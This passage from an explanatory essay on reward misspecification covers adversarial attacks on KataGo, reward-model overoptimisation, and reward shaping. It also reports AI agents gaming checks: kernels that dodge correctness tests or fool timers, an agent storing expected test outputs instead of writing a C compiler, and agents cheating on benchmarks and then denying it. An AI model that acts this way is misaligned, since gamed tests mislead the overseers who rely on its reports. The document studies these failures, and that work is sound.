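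In July 2026, KataGo faced a more ordinary test in a match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received a two-stone handicap and won 2–1, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The extra stones gave him an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning from the start, yet KataGo won one of the three games. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. It was a quiet contest for territory, which Shin won by 11.5 points.

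People using the loop trap had beaten KataGo without a handicap years before Shin's match, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it. Shin's match is better evidence of KataGo's strength in normal play. If the best human player needs two extra stones to win narrowly, KataGo would be the clear favourite without them.

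### Whether KataGo is superhuman

Some people concluded from the attacks that KataGo had never been superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that strong human players can beat the strongest programs. Tseng and colleagues support a version of this view with a test they call human robustness. A program fails if an observer could find moments when a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably turn a loss into a win. KataGo fails even when the person is an amateur, because an amateur can see that the small group inside the loop needs capturing.

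Others point out that people have blind spots too. Wu says that the two-headed dragon, a looped group that looks dead but is alive, confuses human players at first. The contest was also unequal, because the attacker had enormous practice against an opponent that could not learn, and it could use that opponent's network to predict replies. Nobody has trained an attacker in this way, over millions of games, against a top human player such as Shin Jin-seo, who might also have exploitable habits.

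This defence explains how the attacker found the trap better than it explains why the trap kept working. Pelrine learned it from the game records alone. A professional who lost an enormous group this way would look out for it in the next game, and Wu says people usually grasp the idea soon after someone explains it. KataGo needed many new examples and was still vulnerable to variations.

Both sides are right, but they mean different things by "superhuman". KataGo would beat any person who plays normally, and Shin's match supports this, but it does not always play at least as well as a competent person would. A win rate against strong opponents, even the best in the world, supports only the first claim.

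### The reward, the training games or the network

*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) treats having a correct objective and pursuing it reliably as separate requirements. Go lets us separate them because we can almost completely rule out the objective as the cause of a failure. In a game without draws, any reward that is higher for a win than for a loss ranks policies by their probability of winning, so doubling the penalty for a loss would not change which policy is best. A designer could add a bonus for capturing groups inside loops, but only after someone had discovered the trap, and the bonus might encourage bad moves elsewhere.

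The opponents in training are a more likely cause. KataGo and its attacker had the same reward, but KataGo learned to play better than any human, while the attacker learned a strategy that fails against amateurs. Self-play rarely produces large loops, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn from them. If the trap came up in one game in 10,000 and KataGo lost 97% of those games, removing the weakness would raise its overall win rate by about 0.01 percentage points. CoinRun's agent ignored coins in new places for a similar reason.

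On this explanation, designers have to specify the opponents as well as the reward. Self-play asks for a policy that does well against itself, whereas a designer who cares about the worst case wants the policy π that maximises

min over σ of J(π, σ)

The reward is the same in both cases. People who think a correct reward is enough can reply that ideal self-play would find this policy too, and that KataGo needs more varied experience. That may be true, but KataGo had already trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor when Wang and colleagues attacked it.

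Other training methods might supply the variety. Gleave found that in two simple games, training against a population of different opponents did not prevent attacks, but the attacks took longer to learn. Perolat and colleagues trained a program with a method designed to make its play hard to exploit. The program plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger tree of possible games than Go. Testing a comparable Go program against trained attackers would show how much of KataGo's weakness comes from self-play.

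The training games cannot fully explain the weakness, because adding loops to them did not teach KataGo the general idea. Wu thinks the network relies on shortcuts that work for ordinary groups. For example, players can usually tell whether an enclosed empty point will protect a group by counting how many of its four diagonal neighbours the opponent controls, but this rule can fail when the group forms a loop. Wang and colleagues found evidence of the problem inside the network. When they changed one stone to break a loop, the largest differences appeared in a few channels of one layer, and training on loop positions had altered the same channels.

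The gift attack may have a different cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the defences, suggests that it delays the disaster until just beyond what the network can foresee. This would fit the results in one respect, since the gift attack lost more of its effectiveness than the loop attacks did as KataGo searched further.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but all the programs they tested learned by self-play, so their experiments cannot separate it from a general weakness of deep learning. If the weakness is general to deep learning, neither a better reward nor more opponents will be enough by itself, and developers will have to keep searching for failures after training. In Go, a lost game at least proves that a failure is real. When the reward is a proxy, someone would first have to check whether the system had failed at the task or only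 scored badly on an imperfect measure of it.

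## Whether more optimisation and better checking close the gap: GPU code and verifiable rewards

KataGo's developers could train it for longer without worrying about its reward, because winning was the goal. When the reward is a proxy, longer training can raise the score while making the system worse at the real task. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The obvious remedy is to check the system's work more carefully. Computer code is a good test of this, because a program can check whether code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs.

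### What happens under more pressure

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with faulty rewards and trained agents of different abilities in them. They varied the size of the agent's neural network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, agents past a certain level of ability switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward fell sharply.

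The invented boat race from earlier shows how a gradual improvement can have a sudden effect. Circling was worth about 194 points and racing about 98. Suppose circling needs precise timing, and a clumsy boat hits only a share p of the targets as they reappear. Circling is then worth 194p, so racing earns more points until p reaches about 0.51. A boat that improved from hitting 45% of the targets to 55% would therefore switch from racing to circling, and tests on the clumsier boat would have given no warning.

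Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. Reward models learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and treated the gold-standard score as the true score.

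In their reinforcement learning runs, the true score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π₀)

R is the gain in the true score, π is the trained policy, π₀ is the policy before training, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers π gives. If a model learns to always give an answer it used to give one time in 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9, and d, its square root, is about 2.6.

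With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve has these values:

| Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 55 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 7.9 |
| 148 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1 = 4, so the true score peaks at d = e⁴, or about 55. The gain disappears when log d = a/b = 5, at d = e⁵, or about 148. Whatever the constants, the gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

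A small improvement in the proxy can make a large difference on this curve. If b falls by a tenth, to 0.18, the peak moves from 55 to about 95 and the best true score rises from 10.9 to 17.1. Developers would stop training at the peak if they could see the true score, but during training they see only the proxy score, which may still be rising at that point.

Gao and colleagues found that larger language models gained less from this optimisation but peaked at about the same distance, with a similar gap between proxy and true scores. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable agents did more damage. Perhaps even a small language model can produce the kinds of text that a reward model overrates, whereas the agents in Pan's environments needed skill to exploit the faults.

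A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy. In Gao's experiments, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from that policy but did not measurably improve the true score.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The curve used for separate reward models also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

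### Sakana AI's faster kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the calculation in modern AI. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, contains 250 tasks. In each task, a language model has to replace code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with a faster kernel that gives the same results.

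In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could make common operations 10 to 100 times faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models proposed GPU kernels, a program tested them for correctness and timed them, and the best ones served as examples for the next round. The system did not change the language models, but selecting the fastest kernels favoured whatever scored well, as reinforcement learning does.

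People outside Sakana AI ran some of the kernels and soon found that large speed-ups were not real. The company then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It said it had found other exploits and made the tests stricter, and it promised to revise the paper.

Even the original results were less impressive than the announcement. The median speed-up was 1.52 for the 186 tasks where the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, and 1.34 for all 250. For whole neural networks, the median was 0.92 compared with PyTorch's own compiler, so the typical result was slightly slower. The 50-fold gains came from a few operations. Errors in a test are most likely to show up in extreme results like these, because a search for the highest score selects for those errors.

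### What KernelBench changed

According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, models earned high scores by leaving the work to existing library code, returning results already in memory, and making the timer record too short a time. The lab responded by adding a check, independent of the test program, that compares the reported time with the fastest time the hardware allows.

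Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If the standard code took 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel that did all the work could be more than about 1.45 times as fast. A reported tenfold speed-up would be wrong even if the kernel had passed every test.

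The lab also lengthened many tasks, because some had been so short that starting the kernel took up much of the measured time and hid differences between good and bad code. One simple operation now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. Users can also now test kernels on more varied random inputs.

Some tasks had faults that no checker could catch. METR had filtered out 43 of them, including some whose answer was the same for every input. One such task is to average a set of numbers that always add up to 1, so a program that returns a constant answers correctly and very quickly. Calling that cheating would be unfair, because the program does exactly what the task requires. The lab repaired tasks like these where it could and replaced the rest.

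The lab warns that after it fixes exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It recommends that people read any high-scoring code, which is practical for a few record results but not for the thousands of kernels that a training run produces.

### Visible gains and real gains

A kernel can pass all these checks and still be useless in a real program. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study from the company Weco AI, tested this by showing code-writing agents one score and hiding a second. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of the study in an appendix.

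For 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score measured how fast the kernel ran on its own, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole neural network trained when using it. The study also used ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of scheduling, packing and similar problems, where the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set of cases. Agents based on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made 100 rounds of changes to each program.

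In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The study calls all of these reward hacking, although many may involve no cheating. They include kernels that failed when the researchers put them into a network. A real gain can also be too small to detect. If an operation takes 5% of training time and a new kernel doubles its speed, the whole run becomes only about 2.6% faster, which random variation in timing could hide. The percentages are best read as the share of optimisations that did not deliver what their visible score suggested.

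The rate of reward hacking on kernels rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, according to the study's abstract. The full text describes the same figures as the difference between the rates of visible and real success. Either way, the rise is consistent with agents finding the genuine improvements early and then starting to exploit the score.

But at least part of the rise could have a simpler explanation. A task can count as hacked only once the agent has raised the visible score, which takes time. Suppose 35% of tasks had a visible gain after 10 steps and 77% after 100, and three-quarters of the gains were hollow at both points. The hacking rate would then rise from 26% to 58% without any change in how the agents worked. The result still shows that continued search did not correct the hollow gains.

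Asking the models to check themselves had mixed results. In one version, the agent reviewed its work for signs of reward hacking whenever it reached a new best score. This lowered the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on ALE-Bench the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Larger programs and wider tests

Zhao and colleagues then studied 30 larger programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system. Visible tests checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. They scored lower on the hidden tests, and the worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

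On these tasks, stronger models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. But most of the failures were not exploits. In a typical case, an agent wrote a database whose commands worked separately but could not be combined. Greater ability helps a model avoid such failures, even if it also helps the model find exploits when it looks for them.

One agent cheated outright by storing the expected results of the visible tests instead of writing a compiler for the programming language C. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded this version because its visible score was lower, so more optimisation made the result worse in this case.

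Adding visible tests that combined features helped in some cases, reducing the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task. But on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, possibly because the agent could not satisfy so many requirements at once.

A test set with wide coverage can also leave out a whole category of behaviour. Anthropic's Claude wrote another C compiler under human supervision, using a standard set of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler eventually passed them all. It scored 83.3% on the hidden SpecBench tests, losing points mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. The standard tests contained only valid programs. Nothing suggests that Claude was cheating, but the perfect score on the standard tests overstated how complete the compiler was.

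### Selecting on a hidden score

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which hacking fell during optimisation. An AI system repeatedly rewrote the code that controls a research agent, including its prompts, memory and search method. The system kept a rewrite only if the agent then did better on data it could not see. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

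The researchers then tested the agents on kernel tasks that had not been used in the selection. The share of hacked cases fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the last one, below the 39% for an agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the difference came from the code around it. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which changes were responsible, but one candidate is a reminder in the prompt that hidden data would determine the score.

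The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and neural network, so the fall from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine cases, and it comes from a single run. It is still useful evidence that optimisation does not always widen the gap. The effect depends on whether the score used for selection is harder to exploit than the score the agent works on. That advantage may not last if selection continues for long enough, because the hidden score is also a proxy and selection can come to favour results that exploit it.

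### When the checker makes mistakes

Outside code and mathematics, the verifier is often another language model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a second model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. A stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

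At intervals, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger checker, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. An outside medical benchmark gave similar results. The model with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model with the stronger checker was still improving when training ended.

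A more accurate checker therefore prevented most of the overoptimisation that came from checking errors, but it could not correct the criteria themselves. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the medical criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The panel consists of language models with their own biases, so its judgements don't prove that the answers got worse, but the imbalance in the criteria makes that plausible.

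Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this uncertainty by choosing a task whose true score a computer can calculate. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's level of authority. A language model has to identify which features explain the decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can check them all and find exactly which features matter. The true score is high when the model identifies those features and no others.

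They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact verifier and against versions with different faults. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table shows two results, they come from separate training runs.

| Verifier | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules, with one missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
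| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Does not penalise irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The last verifier did the most harm. If three features explain a decision, it gives full marks to an answer that names those three and five others. The exact verifier combines precision (3/8) and recall (1) into a score of about 0.55. The model learned to pad its answers, and in the first run the faulty verifier gave a score of 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

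The verifier with outdated rules did little harm, although its scores were far too low. Training compares several answers to the same question and favours the better ones, so an error does harm if it changes the ranking but not if it lowers all the scores equally. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features ranked the worse of two answers higher about 21% of the time. Similarly, the proxy cost in chip layout was a poor guide to which of two good layouts had better timing.

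The verifier that checked only the decision failed in a different way. The model almost always got the decision right, so nearly every answer earned full marks throughout training, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software and two different models. The faulty verifier gave a worse result than the exact one every time, and in seven cases the difference was more than two standard errors. However, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they could not explain why it was smaller. In one model, better preparation before reinforcement learning raised the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. The model apparently had to be good enough at the task before it could exploit the verifier, which resembles the thresholds in Pan and colleagues' work. The study covers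 only small models and one narrow kind of task.

### Why the reward cannot reveal its own errors

In most applications nobody can calculate the true score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a record of training cannot substitute for it. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is p, while the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and q rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%.

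The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same records. No method that uses only those records can distinguish the two worlds, however much data it has.

Closing the gap requires information from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the accepted answers to establish whether they are correct, and show how to use the results to correct training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced wrong answers and increased correct ones. KernelBench's hardware limit is also outside information and takes much less work than an audit, but it catches only kernels that appear to run faster than the hardware allows.

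### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and doing something the agent has no permission to do. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using.

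Gray Swan tested 20 models. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
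| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results count against the view that more capable models inevitably cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models and has the lowest cheating rate. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training methods have a large effect.

Reinforcement learning can still increase reward hacking when developers do nothing to prevent it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and the lowest rate of reward hacking was 0%. According to Zhao and colleagues, Thaman also found that reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

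### Better aims or better-covered tests

A low rate could mean that a model has learned to do what people intend, or that its developers have trained it not to use the kinds of exploit that tests look for. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which rules out memorised answers, but a model could still have trained on similar situations.

In OpenAI's simulation of realistic work, which used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This makes it less likely that the improvement is limited to public tests. But OpenAI says that Astra's ability to recognise evaluations limits what the results show. A reward-seeking model might behave well simply because it recognised a test.

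Rates of cheating also depend heavily on the task and on how carefully people look. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

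*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much cheating a careful search can find. Earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found that 37.1% of successes involved cheating when the models had no special instructions. The models appeared to solve 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The audits did not cover the same models, which partly explains the difference in their results.

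Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to searching the test system for answers. Better aims alone would not explain this shift, so some of the reduction seems to come from models avoiding the specific behaviour that the instructions mentioned.

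*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a critic who objected that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment. In reply, roon, an OpenAI employee, agreed and expected the measurements to stop working suddenly at some point, but said that Astra was still more aligned than Sol in a real sense. Both claims are reasonable. A model that cheats in fewer situations is more useful and causes less harm, whatever the reason, but its rate of cheating in familiar situations is weak evidence of how it will behave in new ones.

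Even a very low rate of cheating can matter when developers select the best of many attempts. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts involves cheating is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the cheating attempt gets the highest score, as the false C compiler did, a search that selects by score alone will choose it. To prevent this, the developer would need a checker that can recognise that one attempt, even if the other 99 involve no cheating.

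## How much of the result comes from human reward design

Developers who keep the best of many attempts often also try several rewards and keep the best one, so the people who adjusted the reward may deserve part of the credit for a record. AlphaZero is easy to judge because its reward was only the result of the game. Many other systems learned from rewards to which engineers had added many hints about how to do the task.

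### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent rewarded only for success may never earn a reward. For example, an agent that steers a bicycle at random will fall over long before it reaches a distant goal, so training has no success to reinforce. Engineers solve this with reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

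Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which hints are always safe. As in the remedy suggested for OpenAI's boat, each state s has a value that usually rises towards the goal. They call it the potential, Φ(s), and the added reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With the discount factor γ set to 1, this is simply the change in potential. Suppose the bicycle rides from A to B to C and back to A, and the three points have potentials of 0, 3 and 6. The added rewards are +3, +3 and −6, which sum to zero. The same happens on any loop, because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

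(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

In lecture slides on this theorem, Klassen (2016) gives an example in which each move along a short track gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. The table shows the reward an agent gets for moving one place forward and one place back.

| Hint | Forward | Back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
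| Potential that rises by 3 per place | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, an agent that keeps moving back and forth eventually collects more reward than it would get for reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping prevents this because it leaves the penalty for those trips exactly as it was without a hint.

The terms also cancel over a whole episode. After T steps, the discounted total of the added rewards is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the last one. If γ is below 1 and the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. If γ = 1, the designer can make it zero by giving the final state a potential of 0. Either way, every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, may favour a worse policy unless the designer knows more about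 the environment.

Safe hints still contain human knowledge. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the best return available from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect on learning as better initial estimates of the return, so a safe hint gives the agent a head start without changing its goal. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes in robotics relied on simpler hints without this guarantee.

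### Why Sony rewarded passing

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony trained to play the realistic PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Its main reward was the distance it had advanced along the track since its last observation (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*). It also received penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and losing grip.

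This was enough when Sophy drove alone. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the players in a database of lap times, and in July 2021 it beat three leading drivers, each on a different track. On Maggiore, Sophy finished in 114.249 seconds and Valerio Gallo in 114.466. Gallo, who had been able to watch Sophy's route as he drove, later improved to 114.181.

A more literal reward for a time trial would be a fixed penalty for every step until the finish. Sony's agent learned superhuman driving with the hint, but an agent trained with the fixed penalty did not learn to complete the track, according to a sentence from Sony's first draft that a referee quotes in Nature's *Peer Review File*.

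When rewarded only for progress, Sophy learned to follow other cars, because it could earn plenty of reward behind a fast enough car without risking a collision. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it, so that Sophy could not build up reward by repeatedly falling back and catching up, as the bicycle had by riding in circles. In test races between teams of four, removing the passing reward lowered the average team score from 19.7 to 14.9 out of 39 points.

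A passing reward in the safe form could not have stopped Sophy from following other cars instead of passing them, because that form leaves the best policy unchanged. It would add reward for the pass, then subtract it in small amounts for as long as Sophy stayed ahead. Sony's formula uses the change in Sophy's lead without the factor γ, so a lasting pass does increase the return.

The same formula also gives Sophy a net reward for passing a car that soon passes back. Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 and it acted ten times a second, so a reward or penalty ten seconds away keeps about 35% of its value. Gaining 10 metres now and losing them ten seconds later is worth about 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. This may explain why Sophy takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even when the opponent has room to pass back, a weakness Wurman and colleagues observed. J. Christian Gerdes, one of the referees, similarly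 blamed the reward's short horizon when three Sophy cars fell behind while racing one another.

The final reward design had eight hand-tuned components, with weights that varied by track. Collisions were the hardest part because racing rules leave stewards to judge who is to blame. When the engineers tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting driving much too aggressive. The engineers eventually penalised every collision, whoever was at fault, and added extra penalties for the worst kinds.

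People also shaped the result in ways other than designing the reward. A retired competitive driver helped choose situations for Sophy to practise, and a committee used statistics, videos and test drivers' opinions to select from thousands of saved policies. On the Sarthe track, Sophy used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and another for the rest of the race.

Sophy's team lost 86–70 to four top players in July 2021 and won the October rematch 104–52. In between, Sony changed the training, the network, the opponents, some inputs and some rewards, so the two scores cannot show how much the rewards contributed.

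One referee objected that Sophy had succeeded "through plenty of human guidance". Sony's team replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had defined sportsmanship precisely. That is a good justification for the guidance, but it also implies that the algorithm does not deserve all the credit. The engineers chose what to reward, but nobody programmed Sophy's route through a corner. The algorithm discovered how to drive, and Igor Fraga, one of the drivers it beat, said it had found a line that drivers had never realised was possible.

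### OpenAI Five's list of rewards

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions at Dota 2, by two games to none. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which the program makes some 20,000 decisions for each hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives OpenAI's aim as the highest possible chance of beating professionals, but the training reward had 21 weighted items. These are some of them:

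| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Each second outside the assigned part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

Killing an enemy has a negative weight because it also brings gold and experience, and the engineers thought the total reward would otherwise be too high. Destroying a barracks starts with a larger weight than winning, but every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% every ten minutes, so after half an hour the barracks's weight has fallen to about 1.3.

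OpenAI based this reward loosely on the safe form but acknowledges that the guarantee does not apply. *Gym-µRTS* (2021), which provides a simpler strategy game for research, uses a similar reward and warns that in both games an agent can earn more from other useful behaviour than from winning. In the simpler game, a win is worth 10 and each new combat unit is worth 4, so building three units earns more than winning. The researchers did not make the reward for winning much larger because they had heard that large numbers can disrupt learning. They also recorded wins and losses separately, so they could tell when an agent earned a high reward but won few games.

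Sony revised its reward after watching how Sophy drove, whereas OpenAI wrote its list of rewards at the start, based on the team's knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterward. OpenAI's success therefore depended partly on human knowledge of the game, but little on trying many rewards until one worked.

OpenAI also tested how much the hints mattered by training a smaller system on wins and losses alone. This system reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat OG 254. It learned much more slowly than a system trained with the full reward. The algorithm could therefore learn to play with considerable skill without hints, but the experiment was too small to show whether it could have reached champion level.

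Human choices also limited the game. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows about 4.9 million team combinations instead of roughly 22 quadrillion. OpenAI removed several items that let a player control extra units, and hand-written rules decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve. The program received about 16,000 values describing the game at every step, while people had to click to find some of the same information. A similar difference affected AlphaStar's early matches.

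OpenAI then let the public play against the program, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned. OpenAI Five was clearly superhuman at this restricted version of Dota 2, but nobody tested it on the full game.

### How experts choose rewards

Most projects do not document their rewards as fully as Sony and OpenAI did. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts about the last reward they had designed, and 92% said they had used trial and error. The rewards in every publication surveyed for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* were also designed by trial and error.

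Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

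More than half of them (53%) chose a reward that misstated the task, meaning that the best policy under their reward did worse on the true score in at least some layouts. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

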